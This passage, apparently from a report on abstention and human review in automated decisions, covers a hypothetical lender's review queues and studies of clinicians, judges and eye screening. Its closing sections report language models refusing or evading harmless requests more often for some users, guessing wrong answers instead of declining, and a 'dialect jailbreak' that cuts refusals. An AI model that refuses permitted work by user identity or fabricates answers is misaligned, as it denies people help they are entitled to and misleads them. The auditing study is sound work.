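Most alternatives to a single threshold have another drawback. Separate thresholds use each person's group membership when the decision is made. If the groups are defined by race, sex or age, that membership is a protected attribute, and the law may restrict its use. Tasar suggests using a shared threshold where the attribute is unavailable or legally restricted. The imitating models in *Fair Classifiers that Abstain without Harm* use the applicant's file and the confidence score, but they learn from choices that did depend on group, and could reproduce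 those choices through details such as an address. Sorting people into two groups can also hide differences within each group. Tasar found deferral gaps 10% to 29% larger when the groups combined two attributes, such as sex and race.

A single threshold is defensible when confidence is equally accurate in every group, reviewers judge every group's files equally well, and waiting harms everyone about equally. It is the lender's best starting point because it costs least and needs no group label when the system decides. If B's confidence scores are too low, the lender should try getting better information about B's applicants before setting a separate threshold. If reviewers do worse on B's files, the lender should improve the reviewing before sending them more of those files. The no-harm rule should accompany whichever other rule an institution chooses, because a group that waits more and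 still gets less accurate decisions has gained nothing from abstention.

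## Sending withheld cases to human reviewers

Every rule for sharing abstentions depends on somebody reviewing the withheld files. The lender withholds 1,300 a week and can review only 1,000, so after ten weeks the backlog is 3,000 files, which is three weeks' work for the whole team.

### Dealing with the shortage

To control the queue, the lender has to cut the ratio of arrivals to capacity from 1.3 to below 1. A ratio of exactly 1 would stop the growth but leave no time to clear old files or absorb a busy week. Even if the lender cut arrivals to 900 a week, its reviewers would need 30 weeks to clear the 3,000 files.

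The lender can lower the threshold so that the system withholds fewer files, hire more reviewers, or rank the files and review only those at the top. It may also be tempted to hurry its reviewers. The table compares some of these choices, with savings measured against a system that decides every application. The comparison assumes that the system decides any file the reviewers don't reach, that the model has a 22% chance of error on each of the 300 group A files closest to the threshold, and that hurried reviewers get 15% of files wrong instead of 10%.

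| What the lender does | Files reviewed | Weekly saving |
|---|---|---|
| Picks 1,000 withheld files at random | 1,000 | 1,231 |
| Hurries the reviewers through every file | 1,300 | 1,250 |
| Reviews all of B's files and 500 of A's at random | 1,000 | 1,300 |
| Reviews everything except the 300 A files closest to the threshold | 1,000 | 1,540 |
| Hires enough people to review every file properly | 1,300 | 1,600 |

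Ranking the files individually achieves nearly all of the benefit of hiring. The 300 extra reviews would save only 60 units a week, net of their own cost. *Cost-Sensitive Conformal Prediction and Human-in-the-Loop Abstention* gives the break-even cost of a review as the reduction in error costs divided by the number of reviews. For these 300 files, that is 1.2 units each, so the extra reviews would lose money if the lender had to pay overtime at time and a half.

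Lowering the threshold would work as well as ranking if the model's confidence were equally accurate for both groups. But if the model is wrong on 28% of B's files just below the threshold, a lower threshold would automate decisions on some files that reviewers ought to see.

### Ranking files by expected saving

Yu and colleagues rank files by how much a review is expected to save. With r and e again standing for the system's and the reviewer's chances of error, the formula for this lender is

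expected saving = (10 × r) − 1 − (10 × e).

The first term is the expected cost of letting the system decide, and the other two are the costs of the review and of the reviewer's mistakes. Reviewing one file changes the total cost by this amount, whatever happens to the other files. With 1,000 reviews available, the lender therefore saves the most by reviewing the 1,000 files with the largest savings, or fewer if the savings reach zero sooner.

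It follows that each additional review is worth no more than the one before, and that any file chosen under a small budget is still chosen under a larger one. Hiring another reviewer therefore never causes an applicant to lose their review.

The proof assumes that reviews don't affect one another. This is doubtful if reviewers get tired, and false if files wait in a queue, because each file then delays those behind it. In a ranked queue, new files with larger savings keep arriving, so a file near the bottom may never reach a reviewer. Unless the lender lets the system decide the low-ranked files at once, it will create more of the "pending" applications that nobody decides.

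Ranking also lowers group A's abstention rate from 10% to about 6%, while B's stays at 25%. A's selective error rises from 4% to 4.7% because the system now decides 300 of A's doubtful files. B's applicants gain protection from human review relative to A's, but they are now four times as likely as A's to have to wait, up from 2.5 times.

### Reviewers who do worse on one group

So far the reviewers have been wrong on 10% of files from either group. At that rate, reviewing an average A file saves 1 unit and reviewing an average B file saves 1.6, since the model is wrong on 30% of A's withheld files and 36% of B's. The saving for B falls quickly if reviewers are less accurate on its files:

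| Reviewers' error rate on B's files | Saving per B file |
|---|---|
| 10% | 1.6 |
| 20% | 0.6 |
| 25% | 0.1 |
| 30% | −0.4 |

At 25%, the lender would use half its review capacity on B to save 50 units a week. Ranking by group average would put A's files first and leave room for only 200 of B's.

At a 30% error rate, the reviews do more harm than good, even though the reviewers are still more accurate than the model. They would reduce the wrong decisions on B's 500 files from 180 to 150, which prevents 300 units of harm, but the reviews themselves add 500. The lender therefore can't just check whether reviewers are more accurate than the model on the deferred cases.

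In the river study by Yu and colleagues, a reviewer who was right on 90% of the deferred days would have made the final decisions less accurate than the model's alone. The formula predicted that a reviewer would have to be right on about 93% of those days to improve on the model's accuracy. When Yu and colleagues varied the reviewer's accuracy, the break-even point did fall between 90% and 95%.

The lender can estimate its reviewers' error rates by slipping old loans with known outcomes into the queue, but it needs many of them. With 100 test files from group B, an observed error rate of 10% could be about six points too high or too low. Distinguishing an error rate of 25% from one of 30% takes at least 300 files. The test is also imperfect because the lender knows the outcomes only of loans it approved, and those applicants may have been easier to judge than the ones it turned away.

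### Learning to defer

Under the ranking rule, someone has to measure the reviewers' error rate and enter it. In learning to defer, which Madras and colleagues introduced, the system uses past cases to learn where reviewers do well or badly.

Developers usually train a model to abstain by giving it a fixed penalty each time it withholds a decision. In learning to defer, the penalty depends on how wrong the reviewer was on that case, and developers can add a further penalty for using the reviewer. The model therefore learns to defer when the reviewer is likely to do better than it would. The training data must include the reviewers' decisions as well as the right answers. Madras and colleagues prove that the two kinds of training are equivalent if the reviewer does equally well on every case.

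Developers can build such a system in two ways. They can keep an existing model, pass cases whose scores fall between two cut-offs, and tune those cut-offs to account for the reviewers' record. Or they can train a model with a second output, the probability of passing, and send a case to the reviewer when this exceeds 50%. The second way is more flexible because the model can use anything in the file to predict how well the reviewer will do.

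Developers can also penalize differences between groups in the error rates of the final decisions, including those reviewers make. The system will then keep more of a group's cases if reviewers are biased against that group, and send reviewers more if they have extra information that helps them judge it. Madras and colleagues simulated reviewers who were inconsistent, biased or better informed than the model, and found that learning to defer could improve accuracy, fairness or both.

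If the lender's reviewers were wrong on 30% of B's files, a system that had learned this would stop sending them most of those files, and B's applicants would get automated decisions on cases the lender knows to be doubtful. That is the cheapest policy with those reviewers, but the method assumes their error rate is fixed, and the lender can train them or give them better information. Cutting their error rate on B's files from 30% to 10% would be worth 1,000 units a week.

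Learning to defer also needs a lot of data. Yu and colleagues added two versions of it to their river model, using 707 days of data and simulated reviewers who were right 90% of the time. The two versions cost 1.048 and 1.310 units a day, compared with 0.416 for Chow's rule and 0.596 for letting the model decide every day with its cut-off adjusted for the costs. Both versions were simplified and left the original model unchanged, so a full version might do better. A lender with few recorded review decisions would still be wise to start with Chow's rule.

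### Whether a review would change the decision

A reviewer who knows more than the model may still not be worth consulting, because their opinion may not change the decision. Suppose the model gives an applicant a 70% chance of repaying, and the reviewer's opinion could move the estimate to 60% or 80%. If wrongly approving and wrongly rejecting an applicant cost the lender the same, it should approve in either case. *Residual Expertise Is Not Decision Value* proves that the value of consulting someone is the expected gain from the decisions that their opinion would change.

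The study turned this into a score for choosing which cases people should review. Before any review, the score estimates the reviewer's likely answer and the value of any resulting change in decision. The researchers tested it on 500 chest X-rays, using a model's predictions and five radiologists' readings for five conditions, which gave 25 radiologist-condition pairs. For each radiologist, they treated the majority view of the other four as the right answer.

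At budgets of 5%, 10%, 20% and 50%, they compared the score with five other ways of choosing cases: closeness to the point where the best decision changes, the model's uncertainty, the expected improvement in the prediction, a trained deferral classifier and random choice. A sixth comparison used the right answers to show the best result possible in hindsight. The table gives the average gain per case at the 20% budget.

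| Method of choosing cases | Both answers matter equally | Finding disease matters five times as much | Clearing healthy patients matters five times as much |
|---|---|---|---|
| New score | 0.164 | 0.191 | 0.003 |
| Closeness to the decision point | 0.144 | 0.189 | 0.003 |
| Model's uncertainty | 0.144 | 0.149 | 0.000 |
| Expected improvement in the prediction | 0.092 | 0.129 | 0.000 |
| Trained deferral classifier | 0.070 | 0.188 | 0.002 |
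| Random choice | 0.076 | 0.109 | 0.001 |

When both answers mattered equally, the new score beat closeness to the decision point by 14% to 19% at every budget. When finding disease mattered more, the two methods tied in most of the 25 combinations at budgets up to 20%, and closeness was very slightly ahead at 50%. When clearing healthy patients mattered more, hardly any review could change a decision, so no method gained much. Even among the tenth of cases where the radiologist and the model disagreed most, 97% of reviews had no estimated value, compared with 11% when both answers mattered equally.

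The trained classifier did worse than random choice at the three smaller budgets in the first setting, though another version came much closer to the new score.

The lender's error costs are equal, as in the first setting, where choosing the cases closest to the decision point for review achieved at least 84% of the new score's gain. The lender could therefore start with that method and add predictions about its reviewers once it has enough data. The study also advises checking which groups lose human review under any such score, because a mistake about what matters to people could steer reviews away from those who need them.

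All these gains were calculated from readings the radiologists had already made. The calculations assume that whoever makes the final decision combines the model's prediction and the radiologist's opinion in the best possible way.

### How well people overrule an algorithm

Real decision-makers can fall well short of that. *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023) studied judges who could override an algorithm's bail recommendations. When they did, 90% of the judges performed worse than the algorithm, and most made overrides that were no better than random. The other 10% beat the algorithm on both accuracy and fairness. The data came from one US city, starting in October 2016 (NBER, *Algorithms, Judicial Discretion, and Pretrial Decisions*).

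The findings on bail judges may not apply to loan officers, partly because overriding a recommendation differs from deciding a withheld case. The judges chose which recommendations to reject, and some of those may have been sound. Loan reviewers receive the files for which the model's predictions are least certain, so their judgment may add more, and they can also ask for documents.

The differences between reviewers probably matter more to the lender than their average error rate. An average of 10% could mean that half the reviewers get 4% of files wrong and the other half get 16% wrong. Reviewing an average A file would then save 1.6 units if one of the better reviewers did it and 0.4 if one of the others did. The lender should measure each reviewer's error rate before deciding who handles the files with the most at stake.

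### What happens when a prediction is missing

Calculations about deferral are usually based on the assumption that people decide withheld cases as they would without AI. In *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall*, Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2025) tested this assumption with 259 clinicians in a preregistered study (they published their hypotheses and methods before collecting data).

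Each clinician read nine cases of patients in hospital with acute respiratory failure. A patient could have pneumonia, heart failure, chronic obstructive pulmonary disease, any combination or none, and each condition has its own treatment. The clinicians handled the first three cases alone and the other six with an AI model that scored each condition separately. One group saw every score. For the other group, the researchers hid the wrong scores and a few correct ones, and displayed a message that the model "defers to you". The table shows how the clinicians did on the conditions for which the system would withhold its score.

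| | No AI | Score shown | Score withheld |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct treatment decisions | 62% | 50% | 55% |
| Unneeded treatments given | 40% | 55% | 41% |
| Needed treatments missed | 31% | 41% | 42% |

Withholding the scores eliminated the extra unneeded treatments but not the extra missed treatments. Missed treatments rose from 31% to 42%, a statistically significant increase. Overall accuracy fell from 62% to 55%, but this change was not statistically significant. Clinicians also rated cases as slightly harder when the AI withheld a score.

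Jabbour and colleagues suggest that some clinicians may have taken the missing score as a sign that the patient did not have the condition. The clinicians had ticked a box confirming that it did not mean this, so such a confirmation may not be enough to prevent the mistake. Another possibility is that the displayed scores drew attention to the other conditions. Missed treatments rose by 13 points among clinicians who had never used such tools at work and by two points among those who had. This comparison was exploratory, and the experienced clinicians were also older and more often physicians.

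A lender makes one decision about each applicant, so a reviewer would not see some predictions for an applicant while missing others. Jabbour and colleagues mention an earlier wildlife conservation study, with a single yes-or-no task, in which deferral did reduce the harm from wrong predictions. Jabbour and colleagues also used the known diagnoses to choose which scores to withhold, so only about 11% of the withheld scores were correct, whereas the lender's model would be right on 68% of the files it withholds.

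Still, the lender should measure its reviewers' accuracy on files that arrive with the abstention message. If the message raised their error rate from 10% to 17%, the saving per review would fall from 1 to 0.3 for an A file and from 1.6 to 0.9 for a B file.

### How silence affects the advice that follows

An abstention can also change how people treat the system's later answers. *The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance* (Wolczynski, Liel and colleagues, October 2026) reports a preregistered experiment in which 455 participants each made eight personal finance decisions, such as choosing a credit card or paying off debts. They gave their own answer first, then saw the AI's advice and could change their answer.

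For some participants, the AI gave no advice on two of the four decisions from the third to the sixth. They were told beforehand that it would advise only when its input was likely to help, though the researchers chose the two decisions at random. The other participants got advice every time. Everyone got advice on the last two decisions, and the researchers counted how often people switched to the option the AI recommended.

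| Participants | Always advised | Sometimes not advised |
|---|---|---|
| The 30% who rated their financial skills highest | 38.2% | 53.3% |
| Everyone else | 73.4% | 68.1% |

The difference between the two groups' responses was statistically significant, but the fall among the less confident participants was not significant on its own. How skilled participants thought they were predicted their responses, but their actual accuracy did not.

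Withholding some advice seems to have prevented a drop in how often self-described experts accepted it, more than it increased acceptance. Among experts whose first answer was wrong, acceptance fell from 57% to 41% over the session when the AI always gave advice, and rose from 61% to 67% when it sometimes gave none. Wolczynski and colleagues think that constant advice tires experts because they have to weigh every recommendation against their own opinion. Experts did report less mental effort when the AI sometimes withheld advice, but this reduction raised acceptance by only an estimated 2.3 percentage points, so it explains little of the 15-point difference.

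All the advice in the experiment was sound, so accepting it could do no harm. With a less reliable system, accepting more advice could lead to more mistakes. The lender's reviewers probably consider themselves experts. If they see the model's recommendations on some files but not others, they may be more receptive to the ones they see. Newly hired reviewers may be less receptive.

### Withholding compared with selective friction

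The lender could instead use selective friction, which means showing the reviewer an uncertain prediction with a warning rather than withholding it. These predictions are informative, since they would be right on about two-thirds of these files, but reviewers might follow them when they should not.

Suppose reviewers working unaided are wrong on 10% of B's files, while the model is wrong on 36%. If the reviewers see the predictions and adopt one in five without checking them, their error rate rises to about 15%, and the saving per review falls from 1.6 to about 1.1. If they were wrong on 40% of files unaided, adopting one in five predictions would make them slightly more accurate. Friction therefore helps most when reviewers are weak, or when they can tell which predictions to trust.

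The wording on the screen also affects reviewers' decisions. In Albright's *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, bail judges received explicit recommendations in some cases but not others. Lenient recommendations raised the number of lenient decisions in borderline cases by 30% to 40%. Albright thinks a recommendation may change the consequences a judge faces for a decision, perhaps by offering some protection from blame. A loan officer who sees "probably deny" may feel the same protection, even with a warning beside it.

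The clinicians' results partly support withholding, because hiding wrong scores prevented the extra unneeded treatments. But clinicians missed about as many needed treatments when the scores were hidden as when they were shown. Jabbour and colleagues did not test a warning, so we can't tell from their study whether one would have worked better than hiding the scores. In the film-trivia experiments by Marcoccia and colleagues, people who saw an AI's answer almost stopped saying "I don't know", which is a reason to doubt that a small warning would be enough.

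As a compromise, the lender could have reviewers record their own decision before they see the prediction, as participants did in the experiment by Wolczynski and colleagues. The lender would then learn how accurate its reviewers are unaided and whether the prediction helps or misleads them. This takes more time per file, so a lender with a backlog could try it on a random sample of withheld files and compare the results by group.

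### Whether people complete the next step

Some withheld cases need action from the person concerned. A loan applicant may have to send bank statements, and a patient whose retinal photograph is unreadable has to go to an eye clinic.

Johns Hopkins Medicine's *AI-Assisted Diagnostic Tool Shown to Reduce Eye Care Disparities* (2026) describes a study of 3,745 adults with diabetes who came to its eye institute between August 2020 and September 2022. Doctors had referred 3,352 of them, and the other 393 came after AI screening at a primary care appointment. According to The Ophthalmologist, the AI pathway referred patients if the result was positive or the system could not reach a diagnosis. African American patients made up 64.9% of the AI pathway group and 44.4% of the group referred by doctors.

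The study does not show what share of referred patients attended, because it included only patients who came to the institute. The published figures also do not separate patients with a positive result from those with no diagnosis. The AI pathway may well have helped African American patients get care, but the clinics that used it may also have served more of them.

Other studies did measure attendance. *The AI-Augmented Ophthalmologist for chronic ocular diseases* summarizes two trials. In one, 64% of young Americans with abnormal results from on-the-spot AI screening saw an eye-care provider, compared with 22% in the control group. In the other, in Rwanda, 51.5% of patients attended when they heard the AI-supported result immediately, compared with 39.6% when they had to wait for a human grader. *Referral uptake after diabetic retinopathy screening with artificial intelligence-assisted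 care pathways* combined six studies and found that patients were 1.89 times as likely to take up a referral after AI-assisted screening. The results varied widely, and the review attributes much of the increase to better-organized referrals and to helping patients act on their results.

Many people go without follow-up even when they get their result promptly. In a small Australian study, *Real-world artificial intelligence-based opportunistic screening for diabetic retinopathy*, 28 people were referred, nine of them because their images were ungradable. The researchers reached only 15 of the 28, of whom nine had attended their follow-up appointment. The most common reason for not going was forgetting.

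Unreadable images can also take up much of the specialists' time. *Implementation and sustainment of a statewide telemedicine diabetic retinopathy screening network* reports that poor image quality accounted for 59% of referrals in a US programme, about twice as many as diabetic eye disease did. Nearly a quarter of all patients screened were referred because of poor images.

### What a usable handover contains

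A reviewer needs to know why the system abstained, what evidence is available, when the decision is due and who is responsible for it. An entry for one of the lender's seasonal workers might look like this:

| Part | Example |
|---|---|
| Reason | Income varies by season, and the model has few similar past cases. This is not a recommendation to deny. |
| Evidence | Application, credit record and five months of payslips. Bank statements for last winter are missing. |
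| Deadline | Request the statements by day 3 and decide by day 20. |
| Destination | A named reviewer who handles irregular incomes, with a named deputy. |

**The reason** should tell the reviewer what to look into. "Low confidence" is too vague, because it could mean a missing payslip, an unusual job or an outcome nobody can predict. The note that an abstention is not a denial is included because the clinicians may have misread abstentions, and the lender should test whether its reviewers understand it. If the lender withholds the prediction from reviewers, the reason must not reveal it.

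Human reviewers should have some evidence that the model did not have, because a repeated test can fail again. *Diabetic retinopathy at diagnosis of type 2 diabetes in Scotland* followed 3,567 people whose first images were ungradable. At their next screening, 10% had retinopathy and 28% still had ungradable images. When photographs can't be graded, the Scottish screening programme examines the eye directly with a slit lamp, a type of microscope.

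The deadline should depend on how much harm a delay could do. The statewide US programme asked for most referred patients to be seen within three months and about one in eight within one month. The lender must normally respond to a completed application within 30 days, so a deadline of day 20 leaves ten days to fix any problems.

A withheld case should go to a person or clinic that has agreed to take it and has room for it. *In a Large Healthcare System in the Bronx, Teleretinal Triaging* describes a programme whose call centre tried up to three times to book each patient with an ophthalmologist in the same hospital system. The programme advised patients with indeterminate results to follow up as if they had severe disease. The lender could likewise have someone telephone an applicant who has not sent the bank statements. If the reviewer has not decided by day 20, the file should go to the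 deputy, who has ten days left.

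## Checking refusals by language models

The lender's scoring model abstains only when its confidence is below 80%. Suppose the lender also runs a chatbot, built on a general-purpose language model, that answers applicants' questions. A seasonal worker asks whether last winter's income will count, and the chatbot replies, "I'm not able to advise on that." The model may not know the lender's policy, or it may be following a rule against giving financial advice, and the wording would be the same in both cases.

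Instead of refusing outright, the chatbot might ask the applicant, "Could you tell me more about your situation?" That may be a sensible question or a polite way of not answering. If it is an evasion, a program that searches the logs for "I can't" will not count it as a refusal.

The lender needs to know why the model refused because the remedies differ. Giving the model a missing policy document won't help if a rule forbids the answer. The lender can check by repeating the question with the policy included in the prompt. If the model now answers, it probably lacked the information, and if it still declines, a rule is the more likely cause.

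### Guessing instead of declining

A language model that does not know an answer often makes one up. Artificial Analysis, a firm that tests AI models, measures how often this happens. The original test had 6,000 factual questions on 42 topics (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025, *AA-Omniscience*). The firm takes the questions a model failed to answer correctly and calculates the share that got a wrong answer rather than a partial answer or none. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* calls this share the hallucination rate.

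| Model | Effort setting | Wrong answers as a share of questions not answered correctly |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | Maximum | 59% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Maximum | 50% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | High | 11% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | High | 4% |

*OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (Artificial Analysis, November 2026) gives the Astra figure, and *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (Artificial Analysis, October 2026) gives the other three. The effort setting, which controls how much computing a model uses on a question, may matter a good deal. Artificial Analysis lists Carbon at 4% on medium effort. An institution should therefore test a model at the setting it will use.

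A low rate does not mean that a model can answer many questions correctly. LFM3-1.7B, a very small model, scores 8%. Claude Fable 5.2 answers the most questions correctly, 79% at maximum effort. Its net score, the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones, is 67, so it must answer about 12% of all questions wrongly, which is more than half of those it does not get right. A model that could correctly answer only 40% of questions and guessed on 4% of the rest would give about two wrong answers per 100 questions, but it would leave 58 without a full answer.

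The rate is also a poor measure of needless abstention. If a model declines a question it could have answered, its rate goes down, because the refusal adds to the questions it did not answer correctly but not to its wrong answers.

### How scoring rewards guessing

Many tests of language models give one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know". A guess with a 10% chance of being right earns a tenth of a point on average, while declining earns nothing. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai et al., 2025) argues that models learn to guess because developers train and choose them to do well on such tests.

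A penalty for wrong answers changes the incentive. Under Chow's rule, if a wrong answer loses k points, a model should answer only when its chance of being right is above k ÷ (1 + k). With a penalty of 1, as in Artificial Analysis's net score, the threshold is 50%. Matching the lender's 80% threshold would require a penalty of 4. A model tuned to the net score would therefore answer too often for this lender.

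No single score can show how well a model chooses when to abstain. *Strong Yet Controllable LLM Abstention Without Learning to Abstain* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives the hypothetical example of one model that answers 5% of questions and gets 99% of those right, and another that answers 80% and gets 90% of those right. The second gives far more right answers but also far more wrong ones. It might also reach 99% if it answered only the 5% it was surest of, so a fair comparison has to use the same coverage (the share of questions answered) for both models.

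Zhang and colleagues compared two ways of getting language models to abstain, using three open models and three sets of factual questions. One was to train the model to say "I don't know". The other was to train it only to answer accurately and then withhold its least confident answers. At equal coverage, withholding answers had a lower error rate on average than each of three methods that trained the model to abstain, by 1.5 to 9.4 percentage points. Its advantage over the strongest of these methods was modest, with a lower error rate in 17 of 27 comparisons. But withholding answers lets the operator adjust the confidence threshold, whereas retraining with different rewards for abstaining barely changed how many questions the strongest trained method answered.

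The lender could apply such a threshold to its chatbot. It could estimate the model's confidence by asking the same question several times and checking whether the answers agree in meaning. The best results in the study came from reading the model's internal activity, which customers of a hosted model usually cannot do. With either method, the threshold only withholds doubtful answers, so it cannot recover an answer that a rule has blocked.

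### Refusals that depend on the group a request is about

In *Characterizing Selective Refusal Bias in Large Language Models*, Khorramrouz and Levy (2025) adapted 800 requests for harmful content, such as a blog post claiming that people of some nationality do not deserve healthcare. They wrote a version of each request for each of 41 groups and sent every version to GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Llama 3.1 70B, all much older than the models now in use. In this test, a refusal protects the group named in the request, so the groups with the fewest refusals are worst off.

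All three models refused most often when the target was Jews or Muslims, and least often when it was Taoists. Of 21 nationalities, Mexicans had one of the three highest refusal rates in every model, while Americans, Canadians and the French had some of the lowest. Two of the models refused more often for transgender people than for other men and women, but GPT-4o's differences by gender could have been due to chance. Adding "transgender" to a nationality or religion often raised the refusal rate considerably.

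The researchers ran each prompt only once and sorted the responses partly with the models themselves. Human checkers agreed closely with the sorting of outright refusals but much less on whether a model had complied fully or with a disclaimer, so the refusal rates are the more reliable result.

Equalizing these rates by refusing less often for the most protected groups would be a mistake. Khorramrouz and Levy want models to judge a request by its content and intent, which would mean refusing these requests whichever group they target. Their test contained no harmless requests, so it cannot show whether the same models also refuse legitimate questions, such as those about discrimination against Muslims.

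### Refusals that depend on who is asking

Refusing a harmless request deprives the user of an answer. In *Dialect vs Demographics*, Haq and Saldías (2026) gave two models about 2,200 sentence openings from Wikipedia on gender, race, religion and politics, and asked for a one-sentence response. In some versions, the user claimed to be a Black, White or Singaporean man who worked as a sales executive. In others, the user gave no description, and only the wording of the instruction varied, between standard American English, African American Vernacular English (AAVE) and Singlish, the colloquial English of Singapore.

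Alibaba's Qwen-3-VL-8B never refused. The table gives the results for Google's Gemma-3-12B, with 2,201 prompts in each row. Both are small, older models.

| User's description | Language of the instruction | All refusals | Explicit refusals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black man | Standard | 637 (28.9%) | 7 |
| White man | Standard | 455 (20.7%) | 15 |
| Singaporean man | Standard | 414 (18.8%) | 6 |
| None | AAVE | 119 (5.4%) | 3 |
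| None | Standard | 100 (4.5%) | 5 |
| None | Singlish | 18 (0.8%) | 2 |

Gemma explicitly refused only 38 times. The other 1,705 refusals were evasions, such as asking for the full prompt. An auditor who counted only explicit refusals would have missed these evasions and concluded that the model treated the White user worse than the Black user.

Some of the evasions may not really be evasions, because the prompts were fragments such as "Social anarchism has also advocated the conversion", and asking for the rest is a natural response. Haq and Saldías reply that a real need for more context would not depend on the user's race. This is a good answer, because the Black and White versions of the prompts differed by one word, yet the Black user received 182 more refusals.

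The evidence on dialect is weaker. Haq and Saldías describe a "dialect jailbreak", in which writing in dialect nearly eliminates refusals. But their dialect prompts also left out the description of the user, and standard English prompts without the description led to almost as few refusals. Most of the drop therefore seems to come from removing the description. AAVE reduced refusals slightly less than standard English did, and only Singlish reduced them clearly more. Haq and Saldías also wrote the dialect instructions with help from language models, so real speakers might get different results.

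Applicants rarely mention their race when asking about a loan, but some chatbots store facts about their users and add them to later conversations. Haq and Saldías warn that a single mention could affect every answer that follows, though they did not test this. They build on a study by Poole-Dayan and colleagues, in which GPT-4, Claude 3 Opus and Llama 3 8B withheld information more often from users who appeared to have less education, weaker English or a home outside the United States. An ordinary message to a lender can easily reveal those traits.

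### Refusals that depend on the person in a picture

*VISTA* asked six models questions about pictures of people from five ethnic groups. Four of the models, LLaVA-1.5, LLaVA-NeXT, InternVL2 and GPT-4o-mini, refused at most 2.2% of the time for any group. The other two refused far more often:

| Model | Asian | Hispanic | White | Black | Middle Eastern |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-3.5-Vision | 64.7% | 60.5% | 58.3% | 54.4% | 49.1% |
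| Qwen2-VL | 50.8% | 41.4% | 36.6% | 35.4% | 37.5% |

All six are older models. Each percentage comes from 1,000 responses but only ten computer-generated pictures, so part of a gap could come from the particular pictures used. The gaps persisted with ten real photographs of each group.

When declining, Phi-3.5-Vision usually replied that it could not describe the person, while Qwen2-VL more often gave a general warning against judging people by appearance. Both models returned a blank response about 8% of the time, and a search for refusal phrases would miss these blanks.

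Some of these refusals were reasonable, because four of the ten questions called for a judgment that no one's photograph can support, such as what personality the person might have. But the gaps also appeared when the question called only for a description. A low refusal rate does not make a model fair, either. LLaVA-NeXT answered nearly everything, and in one case it linked a Black person's skin tone and facial symmetry to personal qualities.

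### Small models and the "cannot be determined" option

Institutions also use language models to fill in forms. The lender might have a small model read each application and record the type of employment as "salaried", "self-employed", "seasonal" or "cannot be determined". Developers often make small models by distillation, which means training them on a larger model's answers. Rath (2026), in *What the Abstention Option Measures*, studied how distillation changes a model's abstentions.

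Most of the tests used BBQ, a set of multiple-choice questions about social stereotypes. A question might describe a young customer and an old one and ask which struggles with a banking app, with "unknown" as a third option. In half the questions the text gives no basis for choosing, so "unknown" is correct, while in the rest the text contains the answer.

Counting a model's abstentions can miss a change in which questions it abstains on. Rath took one model's recorded answers and moved 5% of its abstentions to other questions, keeping the total the same. Overall scores detected the change in only 10% to 13% of trials, but question-by-question comparisons detected it in at least 95%. After an update, the lender's model could leave the employment field undetermined for as many files as before, but for different applicants.

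Further training can also make a model abstain less, and the loss is larger for some groups than for others. Before distillation, Gemma-2-2B chose "unknown" for 77% of the questions that gave no basis for an answer. After distillation, it named one of the two people in the question in 10% to 15% of the cases where it had abstained. After ordinary training on the same prompts, with answers written by people, it did so in 6% to 10%. The losses from distillation were largest on questions about age and gender identity.

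Some changes are noise, because a model can answer the same question differently on different runs. When Rath ran unchanged models twice, between 0.3% and 27% of their abstentions turned into stereotyped answers, depending on the model. A comparison before and after an update therefore needs a repeat run of the old model to show how much its answers vary without the update.

The obvious way to preserve abstentions is to include examples of them in the training data. Rath tried this with SmolLM2-1.7B, then gave the model science questions that all had a definite answer, with and without "cannot be determined" as an extra option.

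| Share of abstention examples in training | Accuracy without the option | Accuracy with the option | Chose "cannot be determined" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 76% | 73% | 14% |
| 1% | 77% | 34% | 63% |
| 7% | 75% | 4% | 95% |

The retrained models could still answer the questions, but they had learned to abstain whenever a question included that option. Their scores on the usual fairness measures improved, because a model that always picks "unknown" never picks the stereotype. The lender would see an excellent fairness score beside thousands of undetermined employment fields. Its scoring model would have less information about those applicants and might withhold more decisions.

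Smaller proportions of examples, between 0.1% and 0.5%, avoided the collapse on BBQ but made the model 2.5 to 4 percentage points less accurate on questions whose text contained the answer. The largest distilled model in the study had 3.8 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), so larger models may behave differently. The problem also depends on the format. Distilled models abstained at most 5.5% of the time when they answered without a list of options, so a multiple-choice test provides little evidence about how a chatbot will behave.

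### Testing with matched prompts

An institution can test its own model by sending it prompts that differ only in the user's identity. The lender could proceed as follows:

1. Collect questions that applicants really ask, and write down the correct answers. Include some questions that the chatbot ought to decline, because otherwise a model that answers everything would look perfect.
2. Write a version of each question for each group, changing nothing but the words that reveal identity. Add a version with no description of the user and one with a neutral description, which would have separated the effect of race from that of having any description in the Gemma test. Ask people who speak a dialect to write the versions in it.
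3. Use the same instructions, stored user information and effort setting as the live chatbot. Run every prompt several times to measure how much the answers vary by chance.
4. Have people who cannot see the user's group sort the responses, using the categories below.
5. Report the results for each group separately, and for combinations of groups where there are enough prompts.

| Response | Example | How to count it |
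|---|---|---|
| Answer | "Yes, seasonal income counts if you send bank statements." | Answered; check whether it is right |
| Answer with a disclaimer | The same, with a warning to seek advice | Answered; record the disclaimer |
| Lack of knowledge | "I don't have that information." | Refusal |
| Rule | "I can't give financial advice." | Refusal |
| Evasion | "Could you tell me more?" when the question is complete | Refusal |
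| Blank | No text | Refusal |

People should sort the responses themselves, or at least check a sample, because each model has its own stock phrases for refusing. Haq and Saldías built their list of refusal phrases from Gemma's own responses, and two reviewers found that it missed only two or three refusals in a sample of 504. The list might miss many more from another model.

The report for each group should include how often the chatbot refuses questions it should answer, how often it answers questions it should decline, and how often its answers are wrong. For a model that fills in forms, readers can tell from the first figure whether it has learned to pick "cannot be determined" regardless of the question.

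Matched prompts also make the comparison more sensitive. Suppose the lender tests 200 questions that the chatbot ought to answer, each in a version from a group A applicant and a version from a group B applicant:

| Result for the pair | Pairs |
|---|---|
| Answers both | 150 |
| Refuses both | 10 |
| Answers A, refuses B | 30 |
| Answers B, refuses A | 10 |

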